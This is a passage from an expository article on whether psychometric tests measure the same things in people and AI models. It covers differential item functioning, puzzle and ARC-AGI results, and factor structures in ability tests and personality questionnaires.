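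For the algebra questions, Liu and colleagues also estimated the difficulties from only 50 students, about half of the sample, and found a correlation of 0.92 with the full sample. This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5's 0.83, because the 50 students are part of the full sample and the two sets of difficulties therefore share much of their noise. If r is the correlation between two separate halves, the correlation between one half and the whole is √((1 + r)/2). A value of 0.92 therefore implies an r of only about 0.69, and a reliability of about 0.82 for the full sample. Correcting GPT-3.5's correlation for noise in the students' data alone raises it from 0.83 to about 0.92.

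The code study has noisier human data. The published pass rates for each version and level of experience are consistent with 600 student answers in total, or six per task on average. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the measured pass rates have a reliability of about 0.56. Correcting for this noise means dividing each correlation by 0.75, the square root of the reliability. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would rise from 0.37 to about 0.50, but the three correlations near zero would stay there, since 0.02 would become 0.03 and 0.10 would become 0.13.

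In the Korean study, by contrast, hundreds of thousands of candidates took each exam, so the human error rates must contain very little noise. The modest correlations there need another explanation, such as the changed answer format, differences between cohorts, noise in the models' results, or real differences in which items are hard for people and for models.

### Why a high correlation is not invariance

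Suppose that researchers have dealt with all of this and find a true correlation of 0.8. Many individual items would still work differently for people and models.

Suppose item difficulties for people and for models have a correlation of 0.8, and each set follows a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of one logit. The difference between an item's two difficulties then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so a standard deviation of 0.63 logits. ETS classifies DIF as large from 0.64 logits. About 31% of items would therefore have large DIF, about half of them in favour of people and half in favour of models.

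The share depends on the correlation and on how widely the difficulties are spread:

| True correlation | Items with large DIF, spread of 1 logit | Items with large DIF, spread of 2 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 31% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic for broad tests, since the MMLU difficulties that Paquin and Jain estimated had a standard deviation of 2.24. With a spread that wide, almost a third of the items have large DIF even when the correlation is 0.95. A very easy item and a very hard one stay in the same order even if the difficulty of each moves by a logit, so such shifts barely lower the correlation.

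A correlation is also unaffected by differences in the average and spread of item difficulty. If every item were three logits harder for models, the correlation would still be 1, and DIF tests could not detect the shift either. The correlation would also be 1 if the difficulties for models were spread twice as widely around the same average of zero. But an item at +1 for people would then be at +2 for models, and one at −1 would be at −2. If the human spread were one logit, 52% of the items would differ by more than 0.64 logits.

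The last column of the algebra table shows that difficulties can correlate well without agreeing closely. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation with the students, but its difficulties were typically 1.90 logits away from theirs, about three times the threshold for large DIF. Zhou and colleagues note that the students' difficulties only ran from about −2 to 2. Llama 2 had a smaller typical error, 1.37 logits, even though its difficulties were unrelated to the students'. Noise and a general shift both add to GPT-3.5's error, but its average ability was only 0.27 logits above the students', so a shift probably isn't the main cause. A single model's answers also vary less than those of a class, which pushes the estimated difficulties of easy and hard items further apart.

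A low correlation also doesn't establish that models and people find different things hard. The model with an ability of 4 had a correlation of only 0.33 on items without any DIF. To tell whether a low correlation comes from DIF, researchers need many runs, models that make a fair number of mistakes, and answers to the items from real people. The GPT-3.5 data on the algebra questions nearly meet these conditions, but the model is old and there are only 20 items.

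How much the differences distort a total score depends on whether they cancel out. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a spread of one logit, the average difference over 20 randomly chosen items has a standard deviation of only 0.63/√20 = 0.14 logits. A total could therefore be nearly fair even though six of the items have large DIF. This assumes that the differences are unrelated from item to item. On a test with many diagrams, for example, they may mostly be in the same direction and add up.

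## Which items are easy for people and hard for models, which are the reverse, and why?

Mazes, unfamiliar games and everyday questions with a misleading detail have tended to favour people over models, while arithmetic puzzles and history questions have favoured models. Some of these gaps changed greatly during 2026, and their causes are much less certain than their existence.

### Arithmetic puzzles and mazes

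Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles to 104 American adults and three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each puzzle had three to eight right answers. There were five kinds of puzzle, with 20 of each: making 24 from four numbers, finding a shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a board so that none attacks another, and small versions of Minesweeper and Sudoku. The models saw each puzzle as an image and answered it 100 times.

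People got 90.5% of the puzzles right and the models at least 98%, so success rates are a poor guide to which puzzles were harder. The researchers instead measured effort, using the median time to a correct answer for people and the median number of reasoning tokens for models. Reasoning tokens are the chunks of text that a model produces while working towards an answer.

Within each kind of puzzle, the ones that took people more effort also tended to take models more effort, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took the models the most effort and people less than average.

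Pooling different kinds of puzzle can make people and models appear to disagree about which puzzles take more effort, even when they mostly agree within each kind. Suppose that within each of two kinds, effort has a standard deviation of 1 for both people and models, and the correlation between them is 0.65. Average effort on arithmetic puzzles is +1.5 for people and −1.5 for models, and the averages are reversed for mazes. In the pooled data, the covariance is 0.65 − 1.5² = −1.6 and each variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the correlation is −0.49.

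A test of only mazes might show hardly any DIF, because the harder mazes are harder for both groups and any extra difficulty that all mazes share for models would look like lower ability. If the publisher added arithmetic puzzles, the mazes would probably show DIF favouring people and the arithmetic puzzles would show DIF favouring models.

However, DIF concerns the chance of success, not effort. Participants had to enter a whole expression or a path of up to 13 letters for some puzzles and a single cell for others, which affects how long an answer takes. A model may also need many tokens just to describe a picture of a maze. These problems affect comparisons between kinds of puzzle more than comparisons within one kind. Agreement within kinds is also uneven. For Sudoku, the correlation between people and GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.17 across 20 puzzles (95% interval −0.32 to 0.58).

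### Games that people learn without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles a newcomer should be able to work out. Every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests. In the first two versions, the test taker infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal.

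The items in such a test are chosen because they favour people, so it can't be used to estimate how common these items are in general. As with the mazes, a DIF analysis would reveal the difference only if the analyst combined the games with items of another kind.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, informally compares language models' scores of above 90% in many MMLU categories with their scores of below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It treats broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems as separate challenges. By July, however, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the yearly ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

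The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch came from the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. A model's score on each level is the baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared and capped at 100%. People solved all 135 games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. Someone who solved every level using 1.5 times the baseline number of actions would score only 44%.

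Scores also depend on the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, uses an upper-median human action count instead of the second-best. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 15 and a model 20. With the same squared formula, the model scores 25% against the first baseline and 56% against the second. A difference of this size is still small compared with the rise in scores during 2026.

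The table combines the launch scores with later ones from The Decoder, from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last column shows results with settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning:

| Released or tested in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
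| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its provider's settings. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

### How much of the difficulty was in the test setup?

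The two columns differ in the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the model again, keeping its reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The 38.3% in the table is OpenAI's own measurement.

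GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the setup than on the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with reasoning turned off, and 62.7% in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. The article also criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the two models had played under different conditions.

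It is unclear which setup gives the model the same item as a person. People remember what they tried a few moves ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move arguably faces a harder game. But the best settings differ between companies, which makes their models harder to compare. Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, but rules out a harness built for this test or containing knowledge of its format. For a DIF analysis, it is best to treat the harness as part of the item, because a game's difficulty can depend on whether the model retains its reasoning, and a result for one version may not hold for the other.

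### Did the gap close beyond these games?

The ARC Prize Foundation attributes Opus 5's lead in July to stronger reasoning, which helps it explore and plan in unfamiliar games. It also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned new games into compact sets of logical rules. The foundation scored Astra on a semi-private set of games, so the model can't simply have memorised solutions from the public ones. Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly refers to the runs with retained reasoning.

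Other results suggest narrower progress. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both earlier versions of ARC-AGI but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. With retained reasoning it scored 38.3%, so its skill at the earlier grid puzzles only partly carried over.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, is a more direct check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. But the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used, and the two tests may also differ in difficulty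 and scoring.

In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a harness that researchers had built by hand for that game. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same approach.

The scores therefore show that models improved greatly at new games of this type. They are weaker evidence that models improved by a similar amount on items in other formats that people also find easy. Competition results are even weaker evidence of this, since teams may design their systems for the test.

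### Everyday tasks with a misleading detail

Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks resemble the car wash question and contain irrelevant numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, recognised the problem and declined in only 54.8% of the tasks. Eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%.

No people took this test, so we do not know whether they would find these items easy. Nearly a third of people got even the original car wash question wrong, and the new tasks may be easier or harder than that. The failure rates also do not show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers selected for tasks that a strong model failed.

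The study provides evidence about the cause. In all four types of task, models fell for more traps when the task contained more irrelevant numbers. GLM-5.1 identified the problem in its answer but went ahead anyway in 44.0% of all tasks. When the researchers asked about such cases again without the original task, four models gave the right response more than 90% of the time.

For that last result, the researchers asked again only about cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it is not surprising that the model knew about it. In many other cases the model never mentioned the problem, and it may have lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it.

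In another experiment on the whole test, telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible clearly increased the share of traps each avoided. This suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it unprompted. However, every task in the test is impossible, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also makes models object to feasible tasks.

### Quiz questions with indirect clues

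Knowledge questions can favour either side. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared 155 experienced quiz players with about 70 AI systems on questions from Quizbowl, a game in which each question is a series of clues that become easier. The first clue counted as one item, the first two together as another, and so on, for 3,042 items.

They used an item response model with five abilities instead of one:

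P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ rₖ(sₖ − dₖ)))

Here sₖ is the test taker's level on ability k, and dₖ is the item's difficulty on that ability. The weight rₖ measures how relevant the ability is to the item, and the five weights add up to 1.

People did best on questions with indirect clues, such as descriptions of a fictional character that give no names. The largest language models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did best on questions about historical events, which had more specific clues.

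A simplified version with two abilities shows how this produces DIF. Suppose a person has a level of 2 on indirect clues and 0 on history, a model has the reverse, and all difficulties are 0. On an item with a weight of 0.8 on indirect clues and 0.2 on history, the person's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−1.6)) = 83% and the model's is 60%. On an item with the weights swapped, these chances are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both items, the person and the model have the same expected total, yet every item shows DIF of 1.2 logits. If the analyst could match test takers on both abilities separately, the DIF would disappear.

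The method may partly explain the human lead on indirect clues. Only five of the 20 human test takers were single players. The others were groups of 5 to 15 players whose answers the researchers combined, usually by majority vote. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on the complex questions with indirect clues. The questions had also been public since 2011, and Gor and colleagues warn that models may have seen them in training. The results are best read as describing models from 2024, since they include none that reason at length before answering.

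### Dutch words that people could not find

A newer test seems to show items that are hard for people and easy for a model. In *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), each of the 200 test puzzles has three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to "advocaat". Nine native speakers, three per puzzle, got 54.0% right on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning got 88.8%.

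All three people missed 43 of the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of these. But three wrong answers do not mean that nobody could solve a puzzle. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve it, there is still a 34% chance that three random speakers all fail. The numbers of puzzles that zero, one, two and three people solved are fairly similar, which is what we would expect if the puzzles' pass rates among people were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On that assumption, a fourth person would solve about one in five of the 43:

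| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Estimate for one more person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 20% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 40% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 60% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 80% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, looks much like a slightly better than average person. GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.6 to 2.7 logits ahead of the estimate for people in every row, and about 2.2 ahead on average. A person 2.2 logits above average would solve about 69% of the puzzles in the top row, so the model's 72.5% is roughly what we would expect from a very able solver for whom the puzzles work the same way as they do for people. Most of the model's lead could therefore be impact rather than DIF.

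This estimate is rough, and the averages could hide DIF in individual puzzles. Three answers per puzzle are too few to identify which puzzles have any DIF. The best of the people who took the whole test solved 61.0%, so no person in the data can be matched with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which causes does the evidence support?

To test a possible cause of DIF, researchers can write two versions of an item that differ only in the suspected feature and give both to people and models. Suppose adding an irrelevant distance to a question makes it 0.2 logits harder for people and 1.5 logits harder for models. The difference of 1.3 logits does not depend on the choice of anchor.

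The table lists six possible causes, the DIF each should produce and a comparison that could isolate it:

| Possible cause | Expected DIF | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models misread pictures | Items with diagrams favour people | The same item as a picture and as text |
| Tokenisation hides letters from models | Spelling and letter-counting items favour people | A word written normally and with its letters spaced out |
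| Models recall more facts | Items about rare facts favour models | Similar questions about common and rare facts |
| Models saw the items in training | Published items favour models trained after publication | Published items and new ones of the same kind |
| A misleading cue distracts models | Items with the cue favour people | The item with and without the cue |
| People have limited working memory | Items with many steps to keep in mind favour models | People with and without pen and paper |

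Exposure in training can produce non-uniform DIF in which the models' advantage shrinks as ability rises. Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 2 for people, and models that have memorised it pass 95% of the time whatever their ability. At θ = 0, people pass 12% of the time, so the models' odds are about 140 times as high. At θ = 3, people pass 73% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 7. The evidence that this happens is mostly circumstantial. For the Dutch puzzles, an ordinary search program given the Wikipedia descriptions behind the clues found the right word among 2,087 candidates 69.0% of the time, so a model that remembered those descriptions well would have an advantage. Van Noord and Voors argue that exposure alone is not enough, because no open model reached 40%, but larger closed models may remember more of Wikipedia.

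Misreading pictures could explain the results on the mazes and on the chemistry items with particle diagrams. When Wang and colleagues mirrored a Sudoku or Minesweeper board, or highlighted some of its cells, the models changed which correct answer they chose more than people did. This shows that the models' choices depend on how a puzzle looks, but not that they misread it. The models never received the mazes as text, so the extra effort could come from planning a path as well as from seeing the walls. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game, which suggests that it could see that game well enough to play it.

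Tokenisation is the division of text into chunks, often whole words or parts of words, before a model processes it. It is a plausible reason for mistakes about individual letters, but the tests in this section provide no evidence for this because none of them has items about letters. Tokenisation probably does not explain failures on the maze or car-wash items.

Gor and colleagues attribute the large models' lead in history to how much factual knowledge they have. The Dutch puzzles support this explanation less than expected. If models did better because they know more rare words, answer frequency should correlate less with accuracy for models than for people. Instead, the correlation was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. However, the figure for models averages over many small ones, and could be different for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

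Searching through possible answers seems to matter more. Of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.5% without reasoning and 72.5% with it. The best person left 47 of 79 unsolved puzzles blank, which suggests that people often could not think of a candidate answer. Van Noord and Voors found no single cause when they examined the 43 puzzles, but they suspect that the model is better at producing and checking candidates.

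Limited working memory may explain why people find the arithmetic puzzles hard, since they must keep intermediate results in mind while trying combinations. This is a guess, because nobody measured the participants' memory. People also preferred solutions that used the numbers in the order shown and needed fewer divisions, as they might if they were trying to save mental effort. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude showed no clear preference for the displayed order, and Gemini showed a slight preference against it.

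The case for misleading cues is the strongest of the six, because an instruction to refocus on the task's requirements improved the results. But the tasks with more irrelevant numbers were different tasks rather than new versions of the same ones. Without human answers, we also do not know how much the numbers would distract people.

### Why a DIF result needs a date

Most of these comparisons are gaps in performance, not DIF estimates. But the ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that relative difficulty itself has changed. A rise from 20% to 90.4% is about 3.6 logits. If the easier MMLU categories, where models already scored 90%, had become easier by the same amount, scores there would have had to reach 99.7%. That seems unlikely, so the ARC-AGI-2 items probably became easier for models relative to the MMLU items. (This treats all items as equally discriminating, and the two figures may come from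 different companies' models.)

The set of items that are hard only for models can change within months. In March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 games could be classed as items that people solve and AI does not. By September that was out of date, at least with retained reasoning. Gaps can also open in the models' favour, as one did on the 43 Dutch puzzles in the about fifteen months between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

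Any DIF result should name the model versions, the date, the harness and the reasoning settings. Others can check a claim such as "these 20 mazes took GPT-5.6 Sol more effort than its other puzzles in July 2026, at low reasoning effort", but "mazes favour people" is too broad. Human answers probably change more slowly than models' answers, so researchers could collect a large human sample once and retest only the models. They would also need to keep some items unpublished, or they could not tell whether a later model had become better at that kind of task or had learned the test.

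## Does the structure of abilities and traits found in people appear in models?

A test could measure something different in models than in people even if no single item functioned differently. Configural invariance requires the items to group into the same factors in both, and metric invariance also requires the same loadings. On ability tests, models' scores share a strong general factor, as people's do, but the evidence does not show that this factor reflects the same ability. On questionnaires, most studies do not find the human factors in models' answers at all.

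### A general factor in both groups

People who do well on one kind of ability test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this with a general factor, on which every test loads positively. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, found such a factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

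In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten AI benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. If the loadings were all equal, each would be 0.87 and any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.75. But these are tests for AI, and no group of people took the same ten, so there are no human loadings to compare with the models'.

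A general factor can also arise without any general ability. If children aged 5 to 15 take a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a long jump, their results on all three will correlate, because older children do better at each. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflects age.

Scale, meaning a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, could play the same role as age. Suppose that each model's standardised score on each benchmark is

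score = 0.87 × scale + 0.5 × specific skill

where scale has a standard deviation of 1, and the ten specific skills are unrelated to scale and to one another. Any two benchmarks then correlate at about 0.75, as in the real data. Yet among models of the same scale, the ten scores are unrelated. In a sample of models that vary half as much in scale, the correlation falls to 0.43. The figure of 75% therefore depends on how varied the 156 models are, as well as on what the benchmarks have in common.

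Kearns's factor analyses showed signs that model size can be mistaken for an ability in this way. Scale may not be the whole explanation, though. Schooling may have a similar effect in people, and psychologists still disagree about what causes the human general factor. To test metric invariance, researchers would have to give the same tests to people and to many models, and compare the factor loadings while holding scale constant.

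### The same test may call on different abilities

Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three psychological tests used on people and gave them to ten models. One is Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. People who score well on such matrices tend to score well on most other ability tests. Among the models, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average performance on 11 AI benchmarks. If this weak correlation held up, the test would have a much lower loading on the models' general factor than on the human one, which would be a failure of metric invariance. However, the correlation is based on at most ten models, so its 95% confidence interval is at least as wide as −0.57 to 0.68.

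The spatial working memory test gives a clearer reason for doubt. The test taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses points for opening a box that cannot contain one. A person has to remember which boxes are empty, but a model gets a list of all its earlier moves with every turn because it would otherwise have no record of them. When 11 people took the test with such a list, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so the lack of a list accounted for about four fifths of the points they had lost.

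The models' version of the test removes most of what makes it hard for people, yet several models still scored near zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received the picture together with text, although the text added no information about the boxes. Models therefore seem to have difficulty reading the picture and using what it shows. Sühr and colleagues argue that a trait defined for people may not carry over to models even when the item parameters look alike. On this test, people and models could easily have similar scores for unrelated reasons.

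Haznitrama and colleagues then compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a clear correlation with the human pattern (0.72 and 0.79), about as high as the typical correlation between two people. The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Judging from the published p-values, each correlation is based on only about ten test versions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate similarity in some of the eight.

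### Questionnaires that models answer as themselves

Some questionnaire studies don't give the model an identity to answer as. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire this way, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They wanted to know whether the models agreed with statements regardless of content, for example with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

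To measure this, they reverse-scored the reversed items and subtracted their average from the average on the ordinary items. Someone who answers 4 to everything gets 4 − 2 = 2, because a 4 on a reversed item is scored as a 2, and someone who answers consistently gets about 0. Humans averaged close to 0, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a bias of 1.5 would score 0.75 points higher on a questionnaire with only ordinary items than on a balanced one. Its extraversion score would then depend a good deal on how the publisher worded the questions. The difference from people is one of degree, since about 11% of people agree at least as indiscriminately as GPT-4 did. These models are from 2023.

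Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, looked for the factors underlying answers to two questionnaires. They gave both to 365 British adults and to three OpenAI models, with about 400 runs per model. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits, including honesty-humility, with ten items each. The other questionnaire has 42 items on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

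The six-factor model fitted even the human data only moderately well. Its CFI was 0.75, well short of the customary 0.95, and its SRMR, roughly the average gap between observed and predicted correlations, was 0.08. The same analysis produced impossible correlations between factors, above 1, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached no solution for GPT-4. Factor analysis was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo because it gave the same answer to some items in every run. On the dark traits, none of the models' answers were suitable for factor analysis.

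Peereboom and colleagues then derived the factors from the data. The human answers grouped largely as the theory predicts, with one extra factor. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, whatever trait they were meant to measure. We would expect such a factor if runs differ mainly in how readily the model agrees.

It is less clear what this result implies about the models' traits, because the sample consists of repeated runs. If a model has a stable personality, all its runs have the same trait value and differ only by error, so even high loadings cannot be detected in the answers. A single person who filled in the questionnaire 400 times would probably not reproduce the six human factors either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model is comparable to a population, and that nobody can validate a questionnaire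 on one individual.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but the correlations between its total scores cast doubt on what that result means. Across its runs, honesty-humility correlated positively with all four dark traits (0.40 to 0.41), whereas in people these correlations are negative (−0.57 to −0.33). Four nearly identical correlations suggest that one response tendency explains all of them. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as theory predicts, at about −0.23. Someone who checked only these correlations would have concluded that the questionnaires work for GPT-4, although the analysis of its items had found no sensible factors.

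Neither study tested metric or scalar invariance. These tests require a factor model that fits each group separately, and neither study found one that fit an AI model's answers.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Sampling different models avoids the problem with repeated runs. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, emotion, values and well-being, with one item per request. They calculated one summary score per questionnaire for each model, then looked for the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models.

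This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%. If the 45 scores from 50 models were unrelated, the first component would account for only about 8% by chance. However, the summary scores favour a high figure because each one weights the items by the main way in which the models' answers differ. A response tendency that runs through many questionnaires would therefore dominate many of the summary scores. Conventional scale scores might share less variance.

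To find out what the component measures, the researchers had three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rate 300 items on six properties, and could match 289 of the items with the models' answers. Models high on the component tended to endorse items more when they described inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and when they were less socially desirable. The correlations were 0.23 for inner life and −0.39 for social desirability. Both associations remained when the analysis included all six properties, which together explained 22.1% of the differences between items.

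Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret the component partly as a model's readiness to attribute experiences to itself and partly as a tendency to give socially desirable answers. They also asked the models to answer as a typical human would, so that a model could describe feelings without claiming them. The models disagreed less on some items under this second prompt, and a score that gives those items extra weight correlated at 0.86 with the component. This supports their interpretation, but both scores use the same answers to the original prompt, so some correlation was likely anyway.

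The component correlated most strongly, at 0.95, with the summary of an empathy questionnaire. A difference between two people on such a questionnaire is usually taken to mean that one is more empathic, but a difference between two models may mostly arise because one more readily claims to have feelings. Versions from the same company can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 on the component and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5, in a range from −10.3 to 8.1.

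No human sample took all 45 questionnaires, so we do not know how large the first component would be in people. Each model also answered each item only once per prompt, which adds noise.

Some researchers have obtained more human-like structures by changing the method. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from free text and largely recovered the circular arrangement of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed for people. Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios to a personality test and found a strong negative relationship between agreeableness and dark traits. These results suggest that models' answers can have a coherent structure, but they do not show that the original questionnaires are invariant, because the models responded to different material. The GPT-4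 correlations also show that scores can relate to one another as expected even when their items do not group as they should.

### Questionnaires that models answer as simulated people

Other studies give the model a persona, so they test how well it imitates people.

Sühr and colleagues gave a newer personality questionnaire, the BFI-2, to the same three models using 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. Its 60 items cover five traits, and each item is meant to belong clearly to one trait. The human answers show this pattern, but none of the models reproduced it under any of the prompts.

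The table shows results averaged over the five traits for the runs in which models could see their earlier answers. Cronbach's α (alpha) is the usual measure of internal consistency, which is how closely answers to the items on a scale correlate. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often accept 0.7 or more.

| Test takers | α | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three subscales per trait |
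|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

A factor model with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, though neither fit is good. Dividing each trait into its three subscales improves the fit for people but makes it much worse for GPT-4. This drop may partly come from problems in estimating the factor model, since a more flexible model should not normally fit so much worse. A hundred answer sheets is also a small sample for 60 items, and small samples tend to lower the CFI.

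*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is a much larger audit. Its human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in 2020 on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change. The researchers gave 37 recent models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, role and type of employer, and asked each model to answer as those people would.

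The simulated employees' answers distinguished between related traits less well than the real employees' answers did. One measure of this is the average correlation between items from different subscales divided by the average correlation between items from the same subscale. When this ratio is close to 1, two subscales are hard to tell apart. It exceeded the usual limit of 0.85 for 67% of the subscale pairs in the models' answers and 33% (4 of 12) in the human answers.

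Metric invariance allows a relationship found in one group to carry over to another. In this study, relationships in the simulated answers carried over badly to real employees. The researchers trained a prediction formula on the simulated answers, and on average it predicted real employees' results less accurately than assigning everyone the same value (R² of −0.14). A formula trained on human answers reached an R² of 0.28.

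### When similar loadings arise by chance

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the loadings directly, using Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ (phi). If an item's loading is x for people and y for the model, then

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

with the sums taken over all items. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. By a common convention, 0.85 indicates fair similarity and 0.95 indicates practically the same factor.

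These thresholds can be misleading when all the loadings are positive. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for people, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for a model. The item with the highest loading for people has the lowest for the model. Yet φ is (0.32 + 0.36 + 0.32)/1.16 = 0.86, which counts as fair similarity.

To find out how high φ would be by chance, the researchers shuffled the item labels on each model's loadings 500 times and calculated φ again each time:

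| Scale | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

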